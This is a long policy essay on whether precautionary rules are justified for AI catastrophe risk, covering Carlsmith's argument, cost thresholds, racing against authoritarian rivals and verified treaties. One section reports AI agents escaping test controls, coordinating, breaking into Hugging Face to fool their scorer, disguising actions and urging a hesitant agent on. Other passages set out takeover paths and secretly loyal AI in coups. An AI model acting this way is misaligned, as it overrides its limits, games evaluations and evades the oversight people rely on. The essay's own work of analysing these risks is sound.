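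The easiest test to pass is that the worst outcome must be irreversible and far worse than the others. Arbel and colleagues compare human extinction to all the deaths of the Covid-19 pandemic happening every hour for months until nobody is left. But people might lose control of a system that runs a power grid, for example, and suffer badly without dying out. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that someone can accept that AI will take power from people and still question whether the worst forms of this will happen. The exception covers only those worst forms, so its supporters have to show that those forms are realistic.

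### A credible path to catastrophe

People disagree about how much evidence this takes. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible harm, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors examine many people with healthy hearts because sending one heart attack patient home would be much worse. Price thinks this reasoning puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who dismisses the danger of extinction. When the journal *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about an AI doomsday, he replied that its editors could not have had the expertise to be that sure.

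One of Price's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100. In January 1986 managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold, and seven people died. As a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk from AI, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

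A 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe is a sensible bar for taking a danger seriously, which is how Price uses it, but it would be a poor standard for deciding what developers may do. Nobody could show that a new model's risk is below that level, so a regulator who demanded this would in effect be applying the strong precautionary principle.

Thorstad sets a higher bar. He examines an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which predicts what will happen by 2070 in six steps:

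1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Agents that share people's aims will be much harder to build than agents that don't but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the second kind will seek power over people.
5. This will continue until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or ruins its future for good.

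Defenders of steps 3 and 4 often appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will seek it. Thorstad replies that agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the law. Defenders have to establish the much stronger claim that many AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

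Thorstad accepts that developers will probably build agents with slightly wrong goals. An agent that valued people drinking green tea a little too much, for example, would be misaligned but harmless. Experimenters have also seen failures such as an agent meant to water tomatoes that put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry plants. Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will grow into catastrophic ones, because newer models understand much better what people want. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

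### The break-in at Hugging Face

Thorstad was writing just before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents carried out a large attack that no person had ordered. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced the usual safeguards on several of its models to test how well they could attack software. The agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release did most of this. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

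The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack independently. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view of the findings in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately. Instead, about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had found ways to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on one message board in less than a week.

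The agents had already found a way to work out the answers to their test, but they expected an automated scorer to reject answers they had got by cheating. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI says its scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Cotra's team studied, an agent had disguised one action as another, though these disguises were small trials and fairly easy to spot.

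OpenAI blames several patterns in the models' behaviour, including cheating to get a higher score and persisting with tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The record is incomplete because Cotra's team examined only one week and because, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

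These findings weaken Thorstad's point about moral understanding, because a model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it. In its written reasoning, one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" but put the goal first. Another agent stopped because it recognised that it should not harm real systems, and within six minutes a fellow agent pressed it to go ahead.

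Thorstad's main distinction still holds, because the agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI reports that some of them drifted from their own tasks and began to gain access and collect passwords that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this sort of behaviour, but the behaviour falls far short of trying to disempower humanity.

Cotra thinks the incident is closer to an AI takeover than it looks. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way" there. She expects that within about six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The group could then bring in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed more of its work to AI. If governments and armies depended on those models, the agents might be able to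 seize power by force.

Her figure is an impression, since nobody has a scale for such distances, and people would have several chances to interrupt the route she describes. After the break-in, for example, OpenAI locked away the model's weights. But Gardiner asks only that a threat be credible, and people can now describe a path to loss of control whose first steps have happened, which is enough to pass the test of realism. Thorstad's objection is a better reason to think the later steps unlikely.

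### What number to put on it

Recent surveys of how likely experts think an AI catastrophe is are hard to find. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) relies on figures from 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. In one survey of researchers who work on language processing, over a third said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Nearly two-thirds did not say so, and the result doesn't show how likely the others thought such a catastrophe was. The paper adds that these researchers put the odds of extinction at 10 per cent or higher, but it also cites a second survey for that figure, so the figure may describe other people. According to the paper, most experts who warn of extinction claim only that the risk is unclear and nobody can rule it out, not that extinction is likely.

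Sunstein doubts that there is a basis for estimating the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years, whether at 10 per cent, 20, 40 or 60. There are no past frequencies to calculate it from, and he doesn't see how else anyone could work it out. He also warns against assuming that AI is safe because earlier inventions turned out well.

Each of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument is conditional on the ones before it, so the chance of catastrophe is the product of all six probabilities. A person who gives every step an 80 per cent chance gets 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26 per cent. At 50 per cent a step the answer is about 1.6 per cent, and at 20 per cent it is about 1 in 16,000. On whether future agents will seek power, one reasonable person could easily say 20 per cent and another 80 per cent.

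Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, sides with Friedman and thinks a regulator should state the probability she is acting on and try to improve that estimate. He adds that a plausibility test like Gardiner's also needs numbers. He suggests that a 0.01 per cent chance of a reactor accident might be acceptable while a 0.001 per cent chance of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory is not.

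A stated number may still be unreliable. AI seems to be a case of bounded uncertainty with very wide bounds, so a break-even test will settle the easy cases and leave others open.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle and the human right to life already oblige states to regulate AI under international law. They think it is enough that the harm would be extinction and that experts generally agree the risk is above zero. But almost any activity has some conceivable chance of ending in disaster, so this standard would cover far too much.

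Phillips-Robins discusses particle accelerators, which some scientists once suggested had a minute chance of producing a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. The judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. At $600 trillion, a government should ban a $6 billion accelerator if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 100,000. If extinction is a million times worse than that, a chance of 1 in 100 billion would be enough. Anyone could then stop any project by suggesting that it might kill everyone, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

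Most people would choose a 99.999 per cent chance of saving a million lives over the certainty of saving one life. They would probably also accept a very slightly lower chance of saving somewhat more than a million. If they keep accepting such trades, they end up with a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people, and it is hard to say which trade they should have refused.

Phillips-Robins answers that the more extravagant a claim is, the less likely it is to be true. If claiming ten times the harm makes a claim a hundred times less likely to be true, the expected harm falls to a tenth, so exaggerating weakens the argument. He would also require officials to give a convincing explanation in words whenever their calculation depends on a tiny chance of a vast loss.

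The case for worrying about AI can meet that requirement because it rests on more than the size of the stakes. Experienced researchers have described how a loss of control might happen, and some of the behaviour they feared has appeared in tests. The claim that even a one in a billion chance of catastrophe would justify a ban has no such support, and an opponent could equally claim a one in a billion chance that AI will save humanity from an asteroid.

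### Waiting for better evidence

The exception also requires that waiting be imprudent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal and rely on resilience against catastrophe. They don't claim to know how likely catastrophe is, but they expect AI to spread through society much as earlier technologies did, which would leave time to learn.

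The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) supports this view with the history of the Morris worm. In November 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet, and it disabled about a tenth of the connected computers. Within weeks Carnegie Mellon University had announced a team to handle such emergencies, and similar teams later formed in other countries. On this account, the Hugging Face break-in was a lesson that did little harm, and banning such experiments would hold back progress without making anyone safer.

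The history is less reassuring about speed. The foundation says that building that network of teams took until 2005, and it accepts that people don't have two decades this time. OpenAI was also slow to notice what its agents were doing. The agents began leaving messages for one another in May, and an internal team saw some of this late that month, but the people handling a related security problem in July didn't understand the importance of what that team had seen. An alert on 19 July exposed the attack. Cotra fears that later agents will hide from people as well as from automated scorers, so there may be no clear warning next time.

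More experience can also settle only the early steps of Carlsmith's argument. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the idea that governments can dismiss such risks as speculative or wait until they are more immediate. Waiting therefore looks imprudent when the risk is loss of control. But requiring developers to test their models and report accidents also reduces uncertainty, and does so before a catastrophe could happen.

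### Whether precaution would help

A precaution has to make the worst outcome less likely, and some critics deny that precaution against AI would do so. In AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), Bronwyn Howell argues that rules such as the European Union's AI Act suit an older kind of AI, which finds patterns in large datasets. The Act sorts uses of AI by how risky officials expect them to be and requires rigorous testing of the riskiest. Howell thinks this works badly for models like ChatGPT and wants regulators to deal with particular applications case by case.

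A general-purpose model does have more uses than any official could list in advance. But this is an objection to one method of regulating, and it doesn't settle whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Her alternative also would not have covered the July break-in, because the main model involved was internal and had no customers or applications. A rule about how developers test their models could have.

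Narayanan and Kapoor raise the more serious objection that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they call efforts to keep powerful AI in a few hands brittle because they depend on one point of control, whereas resilience spreads the defences across society. They also warn that governments that neglect resilience now may later have to take harsher, less effective measures.

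This argument is most convincing for misuse, where many organisations can protect themselves against the same attackers, and weaker for loss of control. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the agents, but OpenAI was in the best position to stop them. Hospitals and banks can do little about a model that is still inside a developer's laboratory. If Cotra's route is right, the developer's own defences would fail first.

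Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose every rule. Stephen Downes, summarising their essay on his website, quotes three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal processes of government. A law on how AI companies contain their models during tests might have none of these marks, since agents have already escaped, their developer was responsible, and a legislature could pass the law in the ordinary way.

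### What people would give up

AI falls furthest short of Rawls's condition that people care little about the gains they give up. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Someone hoping for a cure for their child's illness cares about those gains. Supporters of restriction who expect AI to be powerful enough to end humanity can hardly expect its benefits to be small.

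Arbel and colleagues offer four replies. The first is that many of the benefits come with harms, as when AI makes a country richer by putting people out of work. This is true of some benefits, but not of finding cancer early. Arbel and colleagues also argue that regulation need not mean a ban.

Their second reply is that avoiding extinction can be worth giving up even enormous gains, because human life is already very valuable and people will keep inventing things without highly capable AI. Many would agree if the chance of extinction were 10 per cent, but few would give up cures for most diseases to avoid a one-in-a-million chance. So the reply depends on how likely extinction is, though maximin was supposed to work without that probability.

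Third, they say that governments could relax the rules in an emergency, for example if people needed powerful AI to stop a pandemic. But relaxing the rules would not immediately provide a model that nobody has built. They recognise this problem and answer that a slight gain in readiness for unknown dangers can't justify having no regulation. That is a good answer for mild rules, but not for a long halt.

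The fourth reply is the strongest. A temporary restriction only postpones most of AI's benefits, because future generations could still choose to speed up. Nobody can undo an extinction. The delay would still cause some permanent losses, because people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure in time.

Arbel and colleagues don't want to ban AI research. They compare AI to nuclear power and work on deadly viruses, which governments permit under strict rules. Sunstein similarly names AI among the dangers for which he would accept strong protective measures. This is consistent with his remark about extraordinary gains, because a protective measure can lower the chance of the worst case without eliminating it. Building no advanced AI would be the surest way to eliminate the worst case, but testing models and containing them securely would preserve most of the gains.

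### Which restrictions the exception could support

How much the exception can justify therefore depends on what a restriction costs. The table uses Posner's $600 trillion as the loss from extinction and shows how far each restriction would have to lower the chance of extinction to break even. The first cost is ten times Scott Alexander's estimate of $25 million for one large company's tests, and the others are invented.

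| Restriction | Cost | Fall in the chance of extinction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers test their models and report the results | $250 million | 1 in 2.4 million |
| Developers also pay for outside audits, secure test systems and some delayed releases | $10 billion | 1 in 60,000 |
| All developers stop training stronger models for a year | $1 trillion | 1 in 600 |
| All governments ban advanced AI indefinitely | $100 trillion | 1 in 6 |

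The first restriction hardly needs the exception. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is only 1 in 10,000, and that testing would remove a hundredth of it, should still support the tests. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, the audits and other measures in the second restriction would be justified if they removed only about a six-hundredth of it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to support both restrictions, without any argument about maximin.

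At the other extreme, an indefinite ban would not break even on these figures even if the chance of extinction were 10 per cent and the ban removed all of it. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than a $600 trillion loss could reach a different answer, but the ban would still give up the gains that make maximin hard to defend here. The exception covers this case only if the probability of extinction is high, and someone who could show that would not need the exception to justify a ban.

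A one-year halt in all countries is an intermediate case. Experts could defensibly disagree about whether it would lower the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 600, so the break-even test doesn't settle the question. The exception could make a difference here, because the halt would mostly postpone the gains and the worst case is irreversible. A regulator who chose the halt would be making the kind of judgement Sunstein allows, though she should revise it as the evidence improves. The case for a halt in one country is much weaker, because it might not delay a dangerous model at all and might cause a catastrophe of its own.

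## Loss of control against an authoritarian lead

If one country slows its AI research and an authoritarian rival does not, the rival may end up with the most capable AI and use it to entrench its power. Some people think this authoritarian lead would be about as bad as losing control of AI. If they are right, restricting AI and refusing to restrict it could both end in catastrophe.

Maximin does not settle whether the United States should race, developing AI as fast as possible to stay in front, or pace its research. Either course could lead to extinction if someone loses control of a powerful model. Either could also lead to endless tyranny if an authoritarian state gets ahead, since a country that races can still lose. Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each course and ignores probabilities, so the two courses tie whether extinction or tyranny is worse.

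A decision-maker could break the tie by choosing the course that makes the worst outcome least likely, but she would then accept a far greater chance of tyranny for a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction. To do better, she has to consider how bad each outcome is, how likely it is under each course, and whether people could recover from it.

### Why an authoritarian lead might last

The case for fearing an authoritarian lead is strongest if the regime could never fall. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), asks why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century didn't last. Hitler lost a war, but Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Change came with new leaders. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping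 in effect privatised farming, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms went further than he intended.

Caplan thinks new leaders softened these regimes mainly because freer countries existed alongside them. Senior officials lost faith in their own system because they could see that foreigners were richer and happier. A regime could protect their faith by cutting off contact with the outside world, but then it would fall behind its neighbours, who might eventually remove it at little risk to themselves.

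A totalitarian government that ruled the whole world would have no neighbours to envy or fear. Caplan also worried about technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans to find secret doubters in the ruling party or treatments to keep the dictator alive indefinitely. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. He wrote that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

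He expected better surveillance to add little, because regimes could already frighten their subjects and the real threat to a regime came from doubters near the top. But Anthropic's *2028* argues that the need for people to carry out surveillance and repression has always limited authoritarian rulers, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers could not manage alone.

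AI might also solve a dictator's problem of succession. If his police and officials were machines, he would have far fewer potential doubters to fear, and he could design the machines to pursue his aims after his death. Someone who finds this plausible could reasonably think an authoritarian lead would be nearly as bad as extinction.

### From a lead to lasting rule

To form a world government, the leading state would have to turn better models into power over other countries and then keep that power. Neither of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 goes that far. In the first, the United States enforces its export controls and stops distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains ground by adopting AI faster, selling cheap models and data centres abroad, and making its hackers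 more capable. Democracies would have good reason to dislike this, but it would be a close contest, far from a Chinese world government.

Caplan himself doubted that a lead in AI would let a country dominate the world. Bostrom had suggested in a 2006 paper that a country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate all the others. Caplan answered that modern communications made it highly implausible that the country could keep its monopoly long enough to do this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a slight lead in AI may not be enough, and that a state may need to be many steps ahead of the others to dominate them. They add that the states behind it can steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it gets that far ahead.

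Having the best AI model is also not enough by itself to conquer another country. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that a country that wants AI-guided drones still needs minerals, factories, engineers and organised military units. This may not reassure an American, since China is strong in manufacturing.

Bauschard is responding to Dario Amodei's claim that Chinese projects could end up "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". He accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that Beijing will control its own AI. This is a little unfair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects could dominate democracies *if* they avoided the alignment risks. How much Amodei should fear this outcome therefore depends on how likely those projects are to avoid them.

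### How the two catastrophes compare

The relevant form of loss of control is one in which AI kills everyone or permanently takes power from humanity. For most people, this is a worse outcome than an authoritarian lead. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million people in less than a century. That number is horrifying, but most of humanity survived. Even in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge killed a larger share of the population than any other totalitarian regime, three-quarters of the people were still alive after three years.

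People disagree about whether it is worse to risk extinction or tyranny. The physicist Arthur Compton, recalling fears that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, said it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

Loss of control also looks more permanent than authoritarian rule. Wars, resistance and failed successions have brought down totalitarian states, but humanity cannot recover from extinction. If AI removed these causes of collapse, the difference would be smaller, though a later ruler might still decide to free people.

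The probabilities are harder to compare. Reasonable estimates for loss of control range very widely. Caplan's 5 per cent averages about half a per cent a century, but he made this guess long before anyone had built a capable language model, and he expected any world government to begin democratically and only later turn totalitarian. His figure fell to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25 per cent if only one remained. These figures are therefore weak evidence about the chance that one country would use a lead in AI to dominate the rest.

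An authoritarian state can use its lead only if its AI stays under control. If the AI escapes, the state's rulers lose power along with everyone else. A person who thinks advanced AI is almost impossible to control should therefore worry less about who builds it first.

A loss of control in Beijing would be as deadly to Americans as one in California, so if Chinese developers took fewer precautions, an American slowdown might make a loss of control more likely. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. One DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These compliance rates measure how easily criminals could misuse the models, but they are weak evidence of whether developers could keep control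 of them. The best-known cases of agents breaking out of their tests in the summer of 2026 occurred at American companies.

### An invented example

Let the worst form of loss of control cost 1 and an authoritarian lead cost A. If A is 0.5, for example, an authoritarian lead is half as bad. For each course, p is the chance that anyone loses control, and q is the chance that the rival takes the lead if nobody does. Then:

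expected loss = p + (1 − p) × q × A

The factor (1 − p) is included because the rival gains nothing from its lead if someone loses control. Suppose racing has a 20 per cent chance of loss of control and a 10 per cent chance that the rival leads, while the chances under pacing are 15 and 25 per cent. The expected loss is 0.20 + 0.08A from racing and 0.15 + 0.2125A from pacing. Pacing has the lower expected loss if A is below about 0.38.

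All the figures are invented. The table shows how the result changes with them.

| Case | Racing: p, q | Pacing: p, q | Pacing is better if A is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20%, 10% | 15%, 25% | 0.38 |
| Pacing hardly helps with control | 20%, 10% | 18%, 25% | 0.16 |
| Pacing helps a great deal with control | 20%, 10% | 10%, 25% | 0.69 |
| Pacing hardly helps the rival | 20%, 10% | 15%, 15% | 1.05 |
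| Pacing helps the rival a great deal | 20%, 10% | 15%, 40% | 0.19 |
| AI is much harder to control | 60%, 10% | 55%, 25% | 0.69 |
| A careless rival cancels the gain in safety | 20%, 10% | 20%, 25% | Never |

In the fourth row, pacing is better even for someone who thinks an authoritarian lead is slightly worse than extinction. In the last row, racing is better for anyone who minds an authoritarian lead at all. So two people who agree on how bad an authoritarian lead and extinction would be can still disagree about pacing because they expect different things of Chinese labs.

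They can also work out A instead of guessing it. Suppose a lasting world dictatorship would be as bad as extinction, and an authoritarian lead that stopped short of it would be 5 per cent as bad. If one lead in ten became a lasting dictatorship, A would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.15, and pacing would be better on the original figures. Racing would be better if the chance of a lead becoming a lasting dictatorship were above about 34 per cent. For someone who thinks such a dictatorship would be twice as bad as extinction, the threshold is about 17 per cent.

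So it matters whether people mean Caplan's world state or Anthropic's close contest. An advocate of racing who describes the first but gives evidence for the second makes A look larger than it is. Supporters of pacing can make the opposite mistake by counting every accident with an AI agent as a step towards extinction.

### Seizing power at home

The example assumes that democracy is safe if the democratic country wins, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. If advanced AI replaced these people, one person might be able to take over a state, even an established democracy.

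Forethought describes three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A president might insist that military robots obey him even when his orders are illegal. The head of an AI company might have his AI systems train their successors to be secretly loyal to him, and those successors might later run military equipment. Or a few people might keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan a takeover or hack into military systems. Plotters may not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

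If this happened in the country with the best AI, the new ruler might dominate the rest of the world and stay in power indefinitely. Racing could make such a takeover more likely, because armies under pressure from a rival may adopt AI soldiers before anyone has tested whom they obey. Forethought also thinks the danger is significantly higher when one project is far ahead of the others, so an enormous lead has a drawback if a single company or agency holds it.

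Suppose that when the home country leads, someone there seizes power 10 per cent of the time after a race and 5 per cent after pacing, and that such a seizure is as bad as an authoritarian lead abroad. If the other figures stay the same, pacing is better when A is below about 0.54, rather than 0.38.

Forethought believes early countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels. These countermeasures include testing models for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and giving several independent groups access to the strongest systems. A country could do some of this without slowing down much, so an advocate of racing might reply that it should race and take these precautions too. But leaders who want to seize power will resist the precautions, and resisting is easier when the country is rushing.

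A coup could also lead to a loss of control. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that plotters would have to trust their AI to take power for them and could hardly use other people to check it. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons people give for racing to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, are also reasons not to race. Advocates of such a race assume that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue from them.

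If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear weapons, the country's government would regard a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the rival's data centres before the project succeeded, hoping to keep the war small. A race would avoid this danger only in three cases:

1. The other government does not know what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, so there is no need to race against it.
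2. The project stays secret, which is unlikely when it needs huge data centres and spies are looking for it.
3. The other government thinks it might win. But then the race is very close, and neither side can spare time for safety.

If a rival's spies can copy the leader's research, the leader's work also speeds up the rival, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. An AI that could defeat the armies of great powers could also defeat the country that built it. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities rose very suddenly, because otherwise other countries would keep up. A sudden rise would leave researchers little time to learn how to control it.

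This is a problem for advocates of racing. If superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, the race is extremely dangerous. If it wouldn't, a country can survive being second, and A is small.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion about racing to build AI that matches the best people at every mental task. They add that aligning AI with its makers' aims would remove only one of several dangers. Someone could misuse an obedient system to seize power, a frightened state could start a war to stop its development, or people could gradually hand their decisions to machines. Laws and treaties to prevent these outcomes take time that a race does not allow. Faster weapons and better tracking of missile submarines could also tempt a nuclear power to strike first. Safety tests lose much of their value in a race, because a country that won't risk stopping gains little from learning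 that its model is dangerous.

### How strong is the argument?

A critic can accept nearly all of this and still favor racing, because the other side may race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare their own view of the choice with that of an advocate of racing. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country.

| Outcome | Advocate of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
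| Both countries hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

Advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's figures, racing and holding back are equally good if the other country holds back, but racing is better, by 1 to 0, if the other country races. A government with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, but any numbers in the same order give this result.

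Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes a country's rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival would hold back 20 per cent of the time if the United States raced. Racing would then be worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 to the United States, and holding back would be better only if it raised the rival's chance of holding back above about 47 per cent. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They also note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination, which would strengthen their case.

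Katzke and Futerman use different values. They value mutual restraint at 10 for each country and racing alone at 2. If both race, each gets 1, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. This is a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back if the other will. If the other holds back with probability x, holding back is worth 10x on average and racing is worth 1 + x, so a country does better by holding back when x is above 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, x would have to be above 1/2. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

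The numbers depend on beliefs about the danger, and a government may not share Katzke and Futerman's. In their own example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds it, and the United States thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as a loss of control. It will then race, although it knows that this might end humanity. It would do better to hold back if it thought that China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that Chinese dominance would be less than about 0.44 times as bad as a loss of control.

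Another possible reply is that governments don't usually go to war over a rival's weapons programme. The United States had a nuclear monopoly in the 1940s and didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep it. But the Soviet bomb left America able to retaliate, whereas an AI that could disable nuclear weapons might not. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict, but players in a game don't risk their own cities. So war is a real danger, but nobody has shown that it is as likely as the argument requires.

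Anthropic wants a lead without a race, a word it thinks wrongly suggests a finish line. It fears that in a close contest, companies would skip safety measures and governments would avoid passing rules. It thinks a lead of a year or two would leave time for caution. That time helps only if the leader uses it to be cautious, and officials who always want a larger lead may not.

A large American lead could also alarm China. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the companies' work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

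### The view from China

Some Chinese commentators already regard American AI as a threat. After Claude Mythos Preview appeared, one cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists also use the idea of "asymmetric strategic stability", under which China is safe as long as each power remains vulnerable to the other. An American AI that removed America's vulnerability would end that safety.

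American statements give Chinese planners some reason to worry. Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and has hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese planner could let A in the formula above stand for permanent American dominance. If she thought that nearly as bad as extinction, she would have the same reasons to race as her American counterpart, and each would take the other's decision to race as proof of hostile intentions.

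It is less clear that China has been racing. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found in 2025 that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the public evidence on investment supported the view that China was racing to human-level AI. But Anthropic says Beijing is highly motivated to lead, has put tens of billions of dollars into chips and AI, and is buying models to coordinate drone swarms. Both may be right, because a government can spend heavily on chips, factories and military uses of AI without trying to build superintelligence first.

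Anthropic and Ó hÉigeartaigh also disagree about what would make China cooperate. Anthropic thinks talks on safety go best when the United States is far ahead, since it can then offer or withhold more. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks talk of a race creates mistrust that makes cooperation harder. Chinese officials would presumably be more willing to sign a treaty that didn't keep their country behind the United States.

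### A verified agreement

The United States and China could also agree to the same limit and check that both keep to it. On the figures in the example, this could be better than either racing or pacing alone. Suppose the chance of loss of control is 10 per cent and the chance that the rival leads is 5 per cent if the agreement holds, and that these rise to 20 and 50 per cent if the rival cheats successfully. The agreement is then better than racing as long as the chance of successful cheating is below about 42 per cent with A at 0.5, or about 30 per cent with A at 1. Inspectors could therefore miss some cheating without making the agreement worse than racing.

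To enforce a treaty on AI, governments would need to limit something they can detect. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty covering all AI would fail, because armies and ordinary companies use much the same systems. They propose limiting only the largest general-purpose projects, which need huge data centres that satellites can see. Governments could also use outside auditors, whistleblower protections and chips that report how they are used.

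A satellite could help enforce a ban on enormous new data centres, but it can't tell whether the chips in a building are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so a limit on the speed of research would need inspectors on site. Enforcement would also become harder if developers learned to spread training over many small sites, or to build dangerous models with far fewer chips.

Inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the computers that train frontier models away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training computers without seeing the military ones. Both governments would have to plan for this before they built the data centres.

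Researchers agree less about how to punish cheating. Katzke and Futerman think fear of a renewed race might be enough to deter it, which is plausible if both governments share their view of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think penalties would have to be very strong and perhaps apply even to small violations, and they find few concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions.

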